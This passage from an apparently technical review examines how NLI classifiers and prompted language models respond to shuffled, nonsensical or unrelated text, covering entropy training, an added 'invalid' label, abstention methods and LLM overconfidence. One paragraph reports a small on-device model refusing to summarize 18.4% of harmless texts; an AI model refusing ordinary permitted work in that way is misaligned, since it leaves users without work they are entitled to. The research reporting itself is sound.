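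A confidence threshold can refuse valid input and accept meaningless input. It would refuse the parachute pair from ChaosNLI, a valid input that deserves low confidence because annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral. It could accept a jumbled hypothesis containing "nobody" and "sleeping", which may get high confidence. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls refusing likely mistakes "ambiguity rejection" and refusing inputs unlike the training data "novelty rejection". A confidence threshold suits ambiguity rejection, but meaningless text requires novelty rejection.

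Li and colleagues tested the argument on BART, trained on MNLI. With the threshold set to accept 95% of MNLI pairs, the model also accepted over 95% of SNLI pairs and over 92% of pairs from QNLI, the question-and-answer task. Entropy and similar scores did no better. Accepting SNLI pairs is not much of a fault, since they are valid NLI pairs that a user would want labeled. The QNLI result matters more because a question is neither true nor false and so cannot be entailed or contradicted.

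### Training for high entropy

Confidence would be a better signal if training had lowered it on invalid inputs, and three groups have tried this. They added a term to the training objective that rewards an even spread of probability over the labels. For valid pairs $(x, y)$ and invalid inputs $x'$, the loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_y(x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{x'} H\big(p(x')\big)$$

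where $H$ is the entropy and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The minus sign before $\lambda$ matters, because with a plus sign training would make the classifier more confident on nonsense. Gupta and colleagues print a plus sign. Sinha and colleagues print an objective that would be right if one maximized it, but write that they minimize it. Both reported the opposite of what the printed formulas would produce, so these are probably slips in writing. Feng and colleagues state the objective correctly.

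| Group | Classifier | Invalid inputs used in training | Accuracy on valid pairs | Effect on invalid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | BiMPM on SNLI | Hypotheses shortened by input reduction | 85.71% → 85.72% | Average remnant grew from 1.50 to 2.20 words |
| Gupta and colleagues | RoBERTa-base on MNLI | All nine destructive rules | 87.31% → 86.11% | Agreement fell to 35% on average |
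| Sinha and colleagues | RoBERTa-large on MNLI | One random word order per pair | 90.5% → 90.8% | $\Omega_{\max}$ fell from 98.4% to 32.8% |

Feng and colleagues applied input reduction to every training example, then continued training the classifier, alternating between valid and reduced examples. When they ran input reduction on the retrained classifier, "Two man is dancing on the street" shrank to "two man dancing" instead of "dancing". The longer version keeps the part that conflicts with the premise about a man and a woman, so the classifier's confidence of 0.717 is easier to justify.

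The improvement on SNLI was modest. Crowd workers' accuracy on the remnants rose from 27.7% to 32.4% for entailment and from 60.6% to 63.9% for contradiction, but fell from 52.7% to 50.5% for neutral. With only 200 examples, changes of this size could be due to chance. But workers came to prefer the remnants over randomly shortened hypotheses, by a clear margin for neutral and contradiction. The method helped more on questions about a passage, where people's score rose from 31.7 to 51.6.

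Classifiers evidently learn more from invalid examples on which they were wrongly confident than from arbitrary fragments. When Feng and colleagues trained instead on hypotheses shortened at random to the same lengths as those examples, the remnants left by input reduction did not get longer.

Sinha and colleagues' results are the most striking, but they are harder to interpret. $\Omega_{\max}$ is the share of pairs that a model labels correctly in at least one of 100 random word orders. After entropy training, it was between 32.8% and 33.4% on every test set, including all three rounds of ANLI, none of which was in the training data. Sinha and colleagues note that no model's $\Omega_{\max}$ came close to zero, and they see room for improvement.

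A score of zero would be the wrong goal, however, because a model would need information about the correct label to miss it on all 100 versions of every pair. A model that picked a label at random for each version would score almost 100%. One that gave every shuffled pair the same label would score about one third, since about a third of the pairs have that label.

Such a model might give each label a probability close to one third, as it was trained to do, with one label always slightly ahead. It might also output "contradiction" with 99% confidence every time, and $\Omega_{\max}$ would be the same. The training objective makes the even spread much more likely, but only the probabilities could confirm it, and Sinha and colleagues do not report them for the retrained model. An agreement of 35% is ambiguous in the same way, but Gupta and colleagues also found that average confidence fell significantly,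 so their classifier had become less certain as well as less consistent.

Li and colleagues discuss a close relative of entropy training called outlier exposure. It replaces the entropy term with a penalty for deviating from equal probabilities, to be minimized:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \log p_c(x')$$

Both versions favor equal probabilities, but this penalty grows without limit as any label's probability approaches zero, so it penalizes extremely confident outputs more strongly. Xia and colleagues' formulas show that label smoothing adds the same penalty for valid training pairs. It therefore lowers confidence on inputs that warrant it, whereas outlier exposure lowers confidence on meaningless inputs.

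### A fourth label for invalid input

A classifier trained with the entropy method still needs a threshold to reject input. The alternative is to add a fourth label, "invalid", and train the classifier on altered pairs with that label. The classifier then produces a fourth score, $z_I$, which can exceed the other three when none of the usual labels fits.

Gupta and colleagues took half of the training examples, applied all nine rules to them, and continued training the fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the combined data. They limited the number of examples from the gradient-guided rules because too many sometimes made the classifier stop learning and give every input the same label. In the table, the first figure in each cell is accuracy on valid inputs and the second is the share of invalid inputs caught.

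| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Threshold only | Entropy training and threshold | "Invalid" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.3% | 83.4% / 58.0% | 86.1% / 89.2% | 85.4% / 97.1% |
| SNLI | 90.9% | 88.0% / 54.7% | 89.7% / 93.5% | 90.9% / 98.4% |
| MRPC | 89.5% | 89.5% / 36.8% | 88.2% / 99.4% | 88.7% / 99.8% |
| SST-2 | 94.0% | 90.4% / 35.8% | 92.7% / 95.4% | 92.8% / 96.4% |

Gupta and colleagues judge the fourth label the best compromise. It did not reduce accuracy on SNLI. On MNLI it reduced accuracy by 1.9 points, more than entropy training did, but caught eight percentage points more of the invalid inputs.

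Whether that is a good trade depends on how often invalid inputs occur. If mishandling a valid pair is as bad as labeling an invalid one, these figures imply that the fourth label is better than an ordinary MNLI classifier when more than about 2% of inputs are invalid, and better than entropy training when more than about 8% are. The share of invalid inputs may stay below 2% in a search engine that returns clean text but exceed it in a program that reads badly scanned documents.

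This calculation assumes that the invalid inputs the classifier receives in use resemble those it was trained on. The 97.1% comes from a test set with the same nine kinds of damage as the training data.

### Nonsense in general or particular kinds of damage

To see how far the training carries over, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on one rule at a time and tested them on the others. The table gives the share of invalid inputs caught for seven of the nine training rules. Classifiers trained on Sort or Reverse behaved much like the one trained on Shuffle.

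| Trained on | Sort | CopySort | Replace | Repeat | Drop | PBSMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 99.6% | 98.8% | 49.5% | 81.0% | 32.9% | 52.3% |
| CopySort | 75.3% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 10.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Replace | 50.2% | 3.7% | 99.1% | 45.3% | 19.3% | 65.2% |
| Repeat | 81.0% | 98.6% | 22.1% | 99.9% | 33.0% | 58.3% |
| Drop | 90.6% | 97.7% | 82.9% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| CopyOne | 55.3% | 11.5% | 45.5% | 55.8% | 15.9% | 12.7% |
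| PBSMT | 25.5% | 36.5% | 76.6% | 65.2% | 58.6% | 98.6% |

A classifier that had learned to recognize nonsense would catch most meaningless inputs of every type. The classifier trained on shuffled text caught nearly all sorted hypotheses but only a third of those with half their tokens deleted, although crowd workers found most such sentences incomprehensible. The classifier trained on CopySort missed almost everything produced by Drop, Replace and PBSMT.

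The classifiers did not simply memorize each rule either. A classifier trained on alphabetically sorted sentences also caught 99.4% of random shuffles and 99.8% of reversed sentences, so it had learned something about broken word order rather than about the alphabet. The results of Sinha and colleagues support this, since training on shuffled MNLI pairs also changed how RoBERTa responded to shuffled ANLI pairs, whose texts are quite different. The classifiers seem to learn something between the two extremes, roughly that the words are in the wrong order.

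Classifiers trained on Drop generalized best, catching an average of 87% of the inputs altered by the other eight rules, compared with 75% for those trained on Shuffle and 33% for those trained on CopySort. One possible reason is that text with missing words still looks fairly normal, so a classifier has to learn what complete sentences look like to detect it, and can then detect more severely damaged text too. Nobody has tested this explanation. Gupta and colleagues do not report how many valid pairs each classifier rejected, so those trained on Drop might have done well partly by rejecting too many inputs.

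Image classifiers have similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, and to put everything else in a third class, using cups and skyscrapers as that class's training examples. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. They conclude that an extra class works only when its training examples represent the inputs the system will later receive, which is often unrealistic to expect.

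Training on outliers can also make a classifier worse at unusual but valid inputs. In another of their experiments, outlier exposure lowered an image classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures that still showed the usual objects. The equivalent in text would be a hypothesis with a missing article or a grammatical error, like SNLI's own "Two man is dancing on the street". Gupta and colleagues tested their classifiers only on intact validation pairs and destroyed ones, so this drop in accuracy has not been measured for NLI.

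It is not clear that a classifier should reject every damaged input. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all nouns from the test pairs and measured how much of a classifier's advantage over guessing remained. RoBERTa kept 72% of that advantage on MNLI, for an accuracy of about 73%, but only 24% on ANLI. Rejecting all MNLI pairs without nouns would therefore discard many correct labels. A confidence of around 73% on these pairs would be more useful than a refusal or equal probabilities for all labels, if the user accepts labels that may rest on annotation artifacts.

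### Separate detectors for unfamiliar text

A detector can also work alongside a classifier without changing how the classifier is trained. One family of methods measures how far the encoder's representation of an input lies from those of the training data. These methods do not rely on the classifier's confidence, but they fail when the representations do not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues showed this for images by training a detector directly on the representations of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which it still could not reliably tell apart on difficult datasets.

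Jumbled text may be easier to reject. Sinha, Jia and colleagues found that even a swap of two neighboring words can usually be detected from the representations of a normally pretrained model. But fine-tuning might weaken this information, and a general measure of distance may give it too little weight.

Detectors of out-of-distribution text have improved recently, but their performance depends heavily on the data. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) keeps the representations of individual tokens instead of averaging them. At a 95% true positive rate, this method reduced the false positive rate from 27.84% to 4.67% on a summarization dataset. On English–French translation, it reduced the rate only from 77.08% to 70.37%, which is still too high for practical use.

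Another approach uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that compares a pretrained model with a version fine-tuned on the familiar data:

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)$$

A high value means that the text is more typical of the fine-tuning data than of text in general. The comparison corrects for ordinary sentences that are improbable only because they are long or contain rare words. Li and colleagues explain that a single probability is not enough because, by Bayes' rule, the chance that $x$ comes from elsewhere depends on how probable $x$ is there relative to how probable it is among familiar texts.

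The pretrained model represents "elsewhere" in this ratio, which is reasonable for legal contracts or film reviews but not for word salad. Word salad is improbable under both models, so the two terms may largely cancel. The pretrained model's probability alone might work better for detecting it. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Malkin and colleagues used GPT-2's probabilities to restore much of the order of shuffled sentences, so comparing a text's probability with those of a few reorderings would probably expose most shuffles. It would not expose a fluent but irrelevant passage.

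### Classifiers that abstain

Research on abstention, also called selective classification, usually has a different goal from rejecting nonsense. It measures coverage, the share of inputs that receive a label, and risk, the error rate among them. If $g(x)$ is 1 for an accepted input and 0 for a refused one, the risk is

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x) \neq y]\big]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

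where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the classifier's label. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces how the methods developed, from thresholds on the softmax output to SelectiveNet, a network that learns to classify and to reject at the same time, and to conformal methods, which use held-out data to reach a chosen accuracy. Some of these methods guarantee a maximum risk with high probability.

Such a guarantee normally assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the held-out data. Meaningless text also has no correct label, so the risk, like the ECE, is undefined for it. A classifier could meet a target of 1% risk on MNLI and still label every jumbled pair it receives.

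This gap matters for current systems. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a program for scientific questions that checks evidence with an NLI model, combines the results and abstains when its confidence is low. If the NLI model is confident about a garbled passage, that confidence affects whether the program abstains. Measuring risk and coverage only on well-formed evidence would not reveal this problem.

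Few studies have yet tested abstention on inputs that differ from the training data, as *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes. The paper proposes a method based on likelihood ratios and tests it on images and text. It concentrates on cases where the inputs change but the same labels still apply, which again leaves out text that no label fits.

Training a model to abstain can also look more effective than it is. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent benefit for language models comes largely from better answers, with little improvement in deciding when to abstain, and cites a similar result for classifiers. Better answers can't explain the gain from the "invalid" label on MNLI, because accuracy on valid pairs fell while the share of invalid inputs caught rose. The classifier got better at rejecting invalid inputs, at least for the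 nine kinds of damage in its training data.

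## Large language models given scrambled, nonsensical or unrelated text

A fine-tuned classifier has to output one of its three labels, even for a jumbled hypothesis. A prompted language model generates text, so its response can be a label, a refusal, a statement that the text makes no sense, or an answer given after putting the words back in order. Gupta and colleagues had to train RoBERTa to use an extra "invalid" label, but adding a line to the prompt gives a prompted model the same option.

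The studies below cover models released between 2022 and 2025. They replaced premises with unrelated ones, shuffled facts and written reasoning, or asked questions with no right answer. None applied the nine destructive rules to NLI pairs or gave a model the same pair in 100 word orders, so none of their figures can be compared directly with RoBERTa's 79% agreement on sorted hypotheses.

### Two ways to read a model's confidence

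A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt lists the labels as A, B and C, a researcher can read off the probabilities of these three letters. They come from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, not over three labels, so they can add up to much less than one. Rescaling them gives a confidence like that of a classifier:

$$p_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B) + P(C)}$$

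*How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula with "Yes" and "No" to measure whether a model accepts a sentence as grammatical. On meaningless input, the rescaling can overstate a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives A 6%, B 2% and C 2%, and the other 90% to words that would begin a refusal. The formula then yields a confidence of 60% in A, although the model would almost certainly have refused.

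The alternative is to ask the model how confident it is, either as a percentage or as a phrase from "very low" to "very high". In a mixed method called P(True), researchers show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and measure the probability the model assigns to the word "true".

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared these methods on six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With confidence read from the answer letters, the models had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10 after pretraining only. The versions trained to follow instructions and prompted in chat format had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.42, although they answered more questions correctly. These figures cover all four answer options rather than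 only the model's choice, so they are not comparable with RoBERTa's 0.11 on MNLI.

The instruction-tuned models were still poorly calibrated when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them to state their confidence in each option in turn as a percentage. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.71. Only one option in four is correct, so if the model was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.71 implies an average stated confidence of about 96%.

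Stated confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 16 points when measured with P(True), 18 points with percentages and 27 points with phrases. The question and answer were identical in both cases, so their content cannot explain the difference.

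### Unrelated premises

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B base their answers on the premise or on what they learned about the hypothesis in training. In their main dataset, Levy/Holt, the premise and hypothesis each connect the same two things or people. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

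They then replaced the connecting phrase in each premise with a random one that fits the same kinds of names. The example became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail that he is a politician. In a manual check, 86.6% of the new premises did not entail their hypothesis, 9.6% did by accident, and 3.8% were undecidable. All the sentences are still readable, and "no entailment" is the right answer for most of them, so this tests whether models use the premise rather than how they respond to gibberish.

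Each prompt contained four solved examples with explanations and offered the three usual labels. McKenna and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as no entailment. In a separate prompt, they asked each model whether the hypothesis by itself was true, false or unknown. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 chose entailment for each answer it gave to that separate question.

| Premise | Told to ignore whether statements are true | Hypothesis called true | Hypothesis not called true |
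|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 77.6% | 63.6% |
| Original | Yes | 74.3% | 57.8% |
| Random | No | 41.3% | 18.8% |
| Random | Yes | 39.0% | 17.6% |

With random premises, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely to choose entailment when it had called the hypothesis true as when it had not. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore the truth of the statements made it choose entailment slightly less often in both cases, but the ratio stayed at 2.2.

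Accidental entailments explain only some of these answers, since GPT-3.5 chose entailment for at least 18.8% of the random premises, about twice the 9.6% that really entailed their hypothesis. The premise still mattered, because replacing it nearly halved the share of entailment answers for hypotheses that GPT-3.5 called true.

This comparison sorts hypotheses by the model's answer, so the ones it labels "true" may differ from the rest in other ways. McKenna and colleagues therefore also changed the names while keeping the correct label. For example, "India exports tons of rice", which entails "India exports rice", became a statement about Helsinki exporting Granny Smith apples. The inference is the same, but the new statement is unlikely to appear in training text. The next table gives recall, the share of true entailments that each model found.

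| Names in the pair | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Placeholders such as "location X" | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Rare names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Common names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

Common names hurt performance more than rare ones in all three models. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the models use names to retrieve memorized statements. Some of the new sentences are also absurd, and a model may have rejected them because it had learned that Helsinki does not export apples. In that case, it would also be answering from memory instead of from the premise.

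Memory helps when it agrees with the correct label. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where memory and label agreed and 10.8 on pairs where they disagreed. PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5. McKenna and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on the original pairs, not with random premises, and its score also dropped substantially when memory and label disagreed.

This resembles the success of hypothesis-only classifiers, but *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that those classifiers learn their cues from labeled NLI pairs, while a language model acquires this bias in pretraining. The paper tries to make use of the bias by having a model write factual variants of a question and using its answers to them as extra evidence.

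### Word frequency as a cue

The models were also more likely to predict entailment when the premise used a rarer expression than the hypothesis. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one. For example, someone who sprints also runs, and "run" is the more common word. McKenna and colleagues combined random premises with placeholder names, so that neither the meaning of the sentences nor the models' memory supported entailment. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were still 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely, respectively, to predict entailment when the premise had the rarer expression.

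Fine-tuning on NLI data strengthens this reliance on word frequency. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found the same frequency pattern across NLI datasets. Models did poorly on pairs that contradict it, and fine-tuned models relied on it more than standard ones. Two of the three researchers had worked on the 2023 paper, so this is more a continuation than an independent check. Using the dictionary WordNet, Cheng and colleagues also found that frequency correlates with entailment between specific and general terms, so relying on frequency often gives the right answer. Shuffling the words would not stop models from relying on frequency, because word order doesn't change how rare a word is.

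### Questions with shuffled facts

Shuffling the text that contains the answer lowers accuracy, and how much depends on how easily the answer stands out. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) tested LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5 on questions that require combining two supplied facts. They changed only the facts for the test question and left the solved examples in the prompt intact.

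On QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, shuffling the words of both facts made little difference. But the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 answered 55% of these questions correctly without any facts, and Flan-T5, which had been trained on QASC, answered 79%. Mehrafarin and colleagues therefore used Bamboogle, whose questions the models mostly could not answer from memory. They wrote two supporting facts for each of 112 questions.

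They also made a version in which the answer was harder to recognize. They lowercased names and scrambled their letters, and turned dates into made-up words. The scores below measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, out of 100.

| Bamboogle prompt | LLaMA 2 (13B) | Flan-T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Question without facts | 6 | 22 |
| Facts in normal order | 74 | 96 |
| Facts shuffled | 63 | 77 |
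| Answers disguised, facts in normal order | 49 | 97 |
| Answers disguised, facts shuffled | 10 | 59 |

Mehrafarin and colleagues call the effect of shuffling on the original questions minimal, which seems to understate losses of 11 and 19 points. Still, both models did far better with shuffled facts than with none. A model can answer a "when" question without working out who did what if the shuffled facts contain only one date.

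Disguising the answers removes this shortcut. Flan-T5 still scored 97 when the facts were unshuffled, so it could find a made-up word from its place in the sentence. Shuffling then lowered its score by 38 points and LLaMA 2's by 39. Both models evidently used word order when nothing else marked the answer.

Part of the larger loss may arise simply because shuffling scatters an answer of several words across the text, and the pieces of a disguised name are harder to collect than "July", "27" and "1953". However, the score gives credit for partly correct answers, and Mehrafarin and colleagues note that Flan-T5's answers looked worse on inspection than its score of 59 suggests.

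### Shuffled reasoning

Newer and much larger models can also extract answers from shuffled text. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, each model wrote its reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The researchers altered this text and gave it back with the problem, followed by "Thus, the answer is". The model had to complete the sentence immediately, without room to solve the problem again.

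| Reasoning supplied | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| Words shuffled | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| Random words | 0.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| None | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The last row rules out memorized answers as an explanation, since the models almost never completed the sentence correctly without the reasoning. This control depends on requiring the models to answer at once. When they could write freely, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46.3% of the problems with no reasoning supplied, and OLMo solved 28.3%.

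The random-word condition is less clear. According to the paper, the replacement words follow the word frequencies of the reasoning text. If they were drawn from the same text they replaced, they would be nearly the same words as in the shuffled version, usually including the answer, and the results could hardly differ so much. The researchers more likely drew them from many reasoning texts combined. If so, the gap shows that the particular words matter, as expected when one of them is the answer.

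An AIME answer is a whole number, and it usually appears several times in the reasoning. Hiding it while leaving everything else in order lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%, so the model could often work out the answer from the remaining calculations. When the researchers inserted a false answer three times as often as the true one appeared, accuracy with shuffled words was 64.9%, about the same as before, so the model was not simply picking the most common candidate. The researchers did not report accuracy with both the answer hidden and the words shuffled, which would show how much of the calculation survives shuffling.

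Shuffling the words of the reasoning lowers accuracy more when the answer is not a single word that survives the shuffling. On programming problems, where the answer is a piece of code, OLMo's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 0.25% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 63.5% to 27.2%. On multiple-choice science questions, the three models lost between 9 and 16 points.

### Word cues, memorized facts or reconstruction

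A model that gives the same answer before and after scrambling may be relying on individual words, on facts memorized in training, or on an approximate reconstruction of the original text. These explanations predict different results in three tests:

| Test | Word cues | Memorized facts | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question without the text | Answer lost | Answer kept | Answer lost |
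| Change the names but not the inference | Answer kept | Answer lost | Answer kept |
| Shuffle a text whose words fit two orders with different answers | Answer kept | Answer kept | Answer kept about half the time |

The predictions assume that a model uses only one method and that the changed names are not themselves cues. Real models mix methods, so the size of each loss matters more than whether a loss occurs.

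Leaving out the text shows that memory contributed a lot on QASC but little on Bamboogle or AIME. Changing the names shows that memory also contributed to GPT-3.5's answers on ordinary NLI pairs.

To look for word cues, Mehrafarin and colleagues deleted words from the QASC facts without shuffling the rest. Deleting the words that matched an answer option lowered accuracy by 15 points for the larger LLaMA 2, 34 for the smaller one and 14 for Flan-T5. Deleting the words shared by the two facts, which a reader needs to connect them, lowered accuracy by 2 points for the larger LLaMA 2 and 7 for Flan-T5. Flan-T5 also scored 95 on Bamboogle when given only the second fact, which usually contains the answer. These results support the view that word cues explain much of these models' performance, although prior knowledge may have made the drops on QASC smaller.

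Evidence on whether models reconstruct the original sentence is weaker. Mehrafarin and colleagues asked their models to restore the shuffled facts without answering the question. LLaMA 2 succeeded on 10% and Flan-T5 on 21%, mostly short sentences such as "a stopwatch is used to measure time". They conclude that the models do not restore word order internally. But writing out the original sentence is harder than using part of its meaning. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, recent models often recovered the meaning of short scrambled phrases without restoring the exact word order. Even a model that restores every sentence on request might not do so when it answers a question.

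The third test in the table checks this more directly, because even a model that is good at reordering words can't tell who won from the shuffled words of "Sam beats John". For fine-tuned classifiers, the comparison by Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy and the part-of-speech analysis by Sinha and colleagues gave weak evidence that the models partly reconstruct the original word order. The studies of prompted models described here did not include such a comparison.

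NLI pairs like those in HANS would be well suited to testing whether a model relies on word overlap or reconstructs scrambled sentences. Suppose the premise is a shuffled version of "The doctor saw the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The doctor saw the lawyer". A model that relies on word overlap should predict entailment with high confidence. A model that reconstructs the premise should be less confident, because "The lawyer saw the doctor" fits the shuffled words equally well. A prompted model could also generate an explanation that the premise is ambiguous.

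### Detecting nonsense and declining to answer

Language models can often identify ungrammatical sentences when asked. Ide and colleagues took pairs of sentences such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", asked models whether each sentence was grammatical, and compared the probabilities of "Yes". On an English test with 67,000 such pairs, this method picked the correct sentence 89.0% of the time with Qwen2, about the same as the majority vote of 20 crowd workers, at 88.6%. Comparing the probabilities of the sentences themselves gave 80.4%.

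All the models did worse on errors where the bad sentence just reorders the words of the good one. These sentences are far less damaged than an alphabetically sorted hypothesis, so the weakness may not extend to word salad. But the experiment does show that what a model appears to detect depends on how researchers ask.

NLI prompts usually don't include a question about whether the text is meaningful. In the experiments by McKenna and colleagues, the prompt listed three labels, and the models chose one of them for every question in the development set. Even if a model could identify text as meaningless, its answers to such a prompt may never show it.

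In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how much confidence scientists had placed in statements from reports by the UN's climate panel. As a check, they replaced the statements with satirical news from The Onion and grammatical sentences that make no sense. The models answered "I don't know" at what the paper calls "relatively high rates", but it gives no percentages with that description. Because the nonsense sentences were grammatical, the result is only weak evidence of how models handle jumbled words.

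On the real climate statements, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large was right 53.7% of the time, more often than any of the language models without web search. The best of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 48.7%. However, the smaller RoBERTa classifier could output only the four confidence levels, so it could not have answered "I don't know" to the nonsense. Lacombe and colleagues also found that giving language models larger reasoning budgets made them more overconfident.

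Some models rarely decline to answer, even when a question has no correct answer. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, wrote 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that does not exist. The right response is to decline or to correct the premise. They tested the on-device language model that Apple offers developers, which has about 3 billion parameters, and three models of similar size. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave a confidence score of at least 80 out of 100.

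| Model | Confident answers to false-premise questions |
|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% |
| Ministral-3B | 7.3% |

Apple's model declined or corrected the premise in the other 30.9% of cases. All four models are small, so size alone cannot explain the differences. The setup may partly explain them, because Apple's model ran on a laptop with a tool that forces its output into a fixed structure, while the others ran on a remote service. Declining more often would not necessarily be an improvement, since Apple's model also refused to summarize 18.4% of 310 harmless texts, while the other three refused none.

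### Overconfidence in general

The average stated confidence of Apple's model was 98.8% on ordinary factual questions, and 67.9% of its answers were both confident and wrong. Correct answers did not tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. A threshold on stated confidence would therefore be useless for finding errors, let alone meaningless questions.

Larger models do better but are still overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study that tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions but mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia and questions about a reading passage.

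Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age, which varied the difficulty without changing the type of question. The models also estimated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official life tables provided the actual probability. For the one-year range, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, but the actual figure was 9.6%. Models sold as reasoning models adjusted much better to difficulty overall, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others.

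If confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, a model that labels scrambled text instead of refusing will probably be too confident in those labels as well. But all these questions made sense, and a model may treat gibberish as a different kind of input instead of a very hard question.

Pandey and colleagues got a better warning signal by having their program draw several answers to the same question, with some randomness, and decline to answer whenever the answers differed. This reduced confident answers that should not have been given from 75% to 3%, and raised accuracy on the questions it still answered from 43% to 83%. The method catches invented answers because they tend to vary. It would not catch a model that, like RoBERTa, gives a jumbled hypothesis the same label for most word orders, because a model that relies on a stable word cue can give the same unjustified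 answer every time.

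## Whether these results show that the models do not understand text

Gupta and colleagues conclude from their results that the models do not understand language. Sinha and colleagues, who found similar results, claim only that the models do not yet "know syntax" in the systematic way people do. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that understanding a sentence requires using its structure.

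### The argument step by step

Neither paper numbers its premises. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Understanding a sentence requires using its structure, which English marks largely through word order.
2. A sorted or shuffled sentence no longer has that structure.
3. Classifiers usually give such a sentence the same label as the original, with high confidence.
4. So the label for the scrambled sentence does not come from understanding.
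5. The classifier arrives at its label for the normal sentence in the same way.
6. So that label does not come from understanding either.

The experiments on invalid inputs directly establish only step 3. Neither paper states step 5, but the argument needs it to apply to normal text. RoBERTa gave the same label before and after the words were sorted for 79% of MNLI pairs. The best reason to accept step 5 is that a single process that mostly ignores word order would explain this result simply, without assuming a separate method for jumbled text.

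### Classifiers that ignore changes they should notice

Research on images offers a reason to expect such a process. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied changes that alter the correct label but leave the classifier's output the same. Most earlier work had looked for the opposite, small changes that alter the output but not the correct label. If $D(x)$ is the classifier's label and $o(x)$ is the label a human judge would give, they looked for an altered input $x^*$ such that

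$$D(x^*) = D(x) \quad \text{but} \quad o(x^*) \neq o(x)$$

They call a classifier excessively invariant if it fails in this way. To find examples, they built an image classifier that discards no information, so they could run it backwards from its output to a picture. The output includes 1,000 scores, one per class, which determine the label. The rest of the output has no effect on the label. They combined the scores from one photograph with the rest of the output from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first.

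The network was about as accurate as standard ones, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7% and 30.4% for two of them. ResNet152, a standard network, failed in the same way when researchers searched for suitable pictures.

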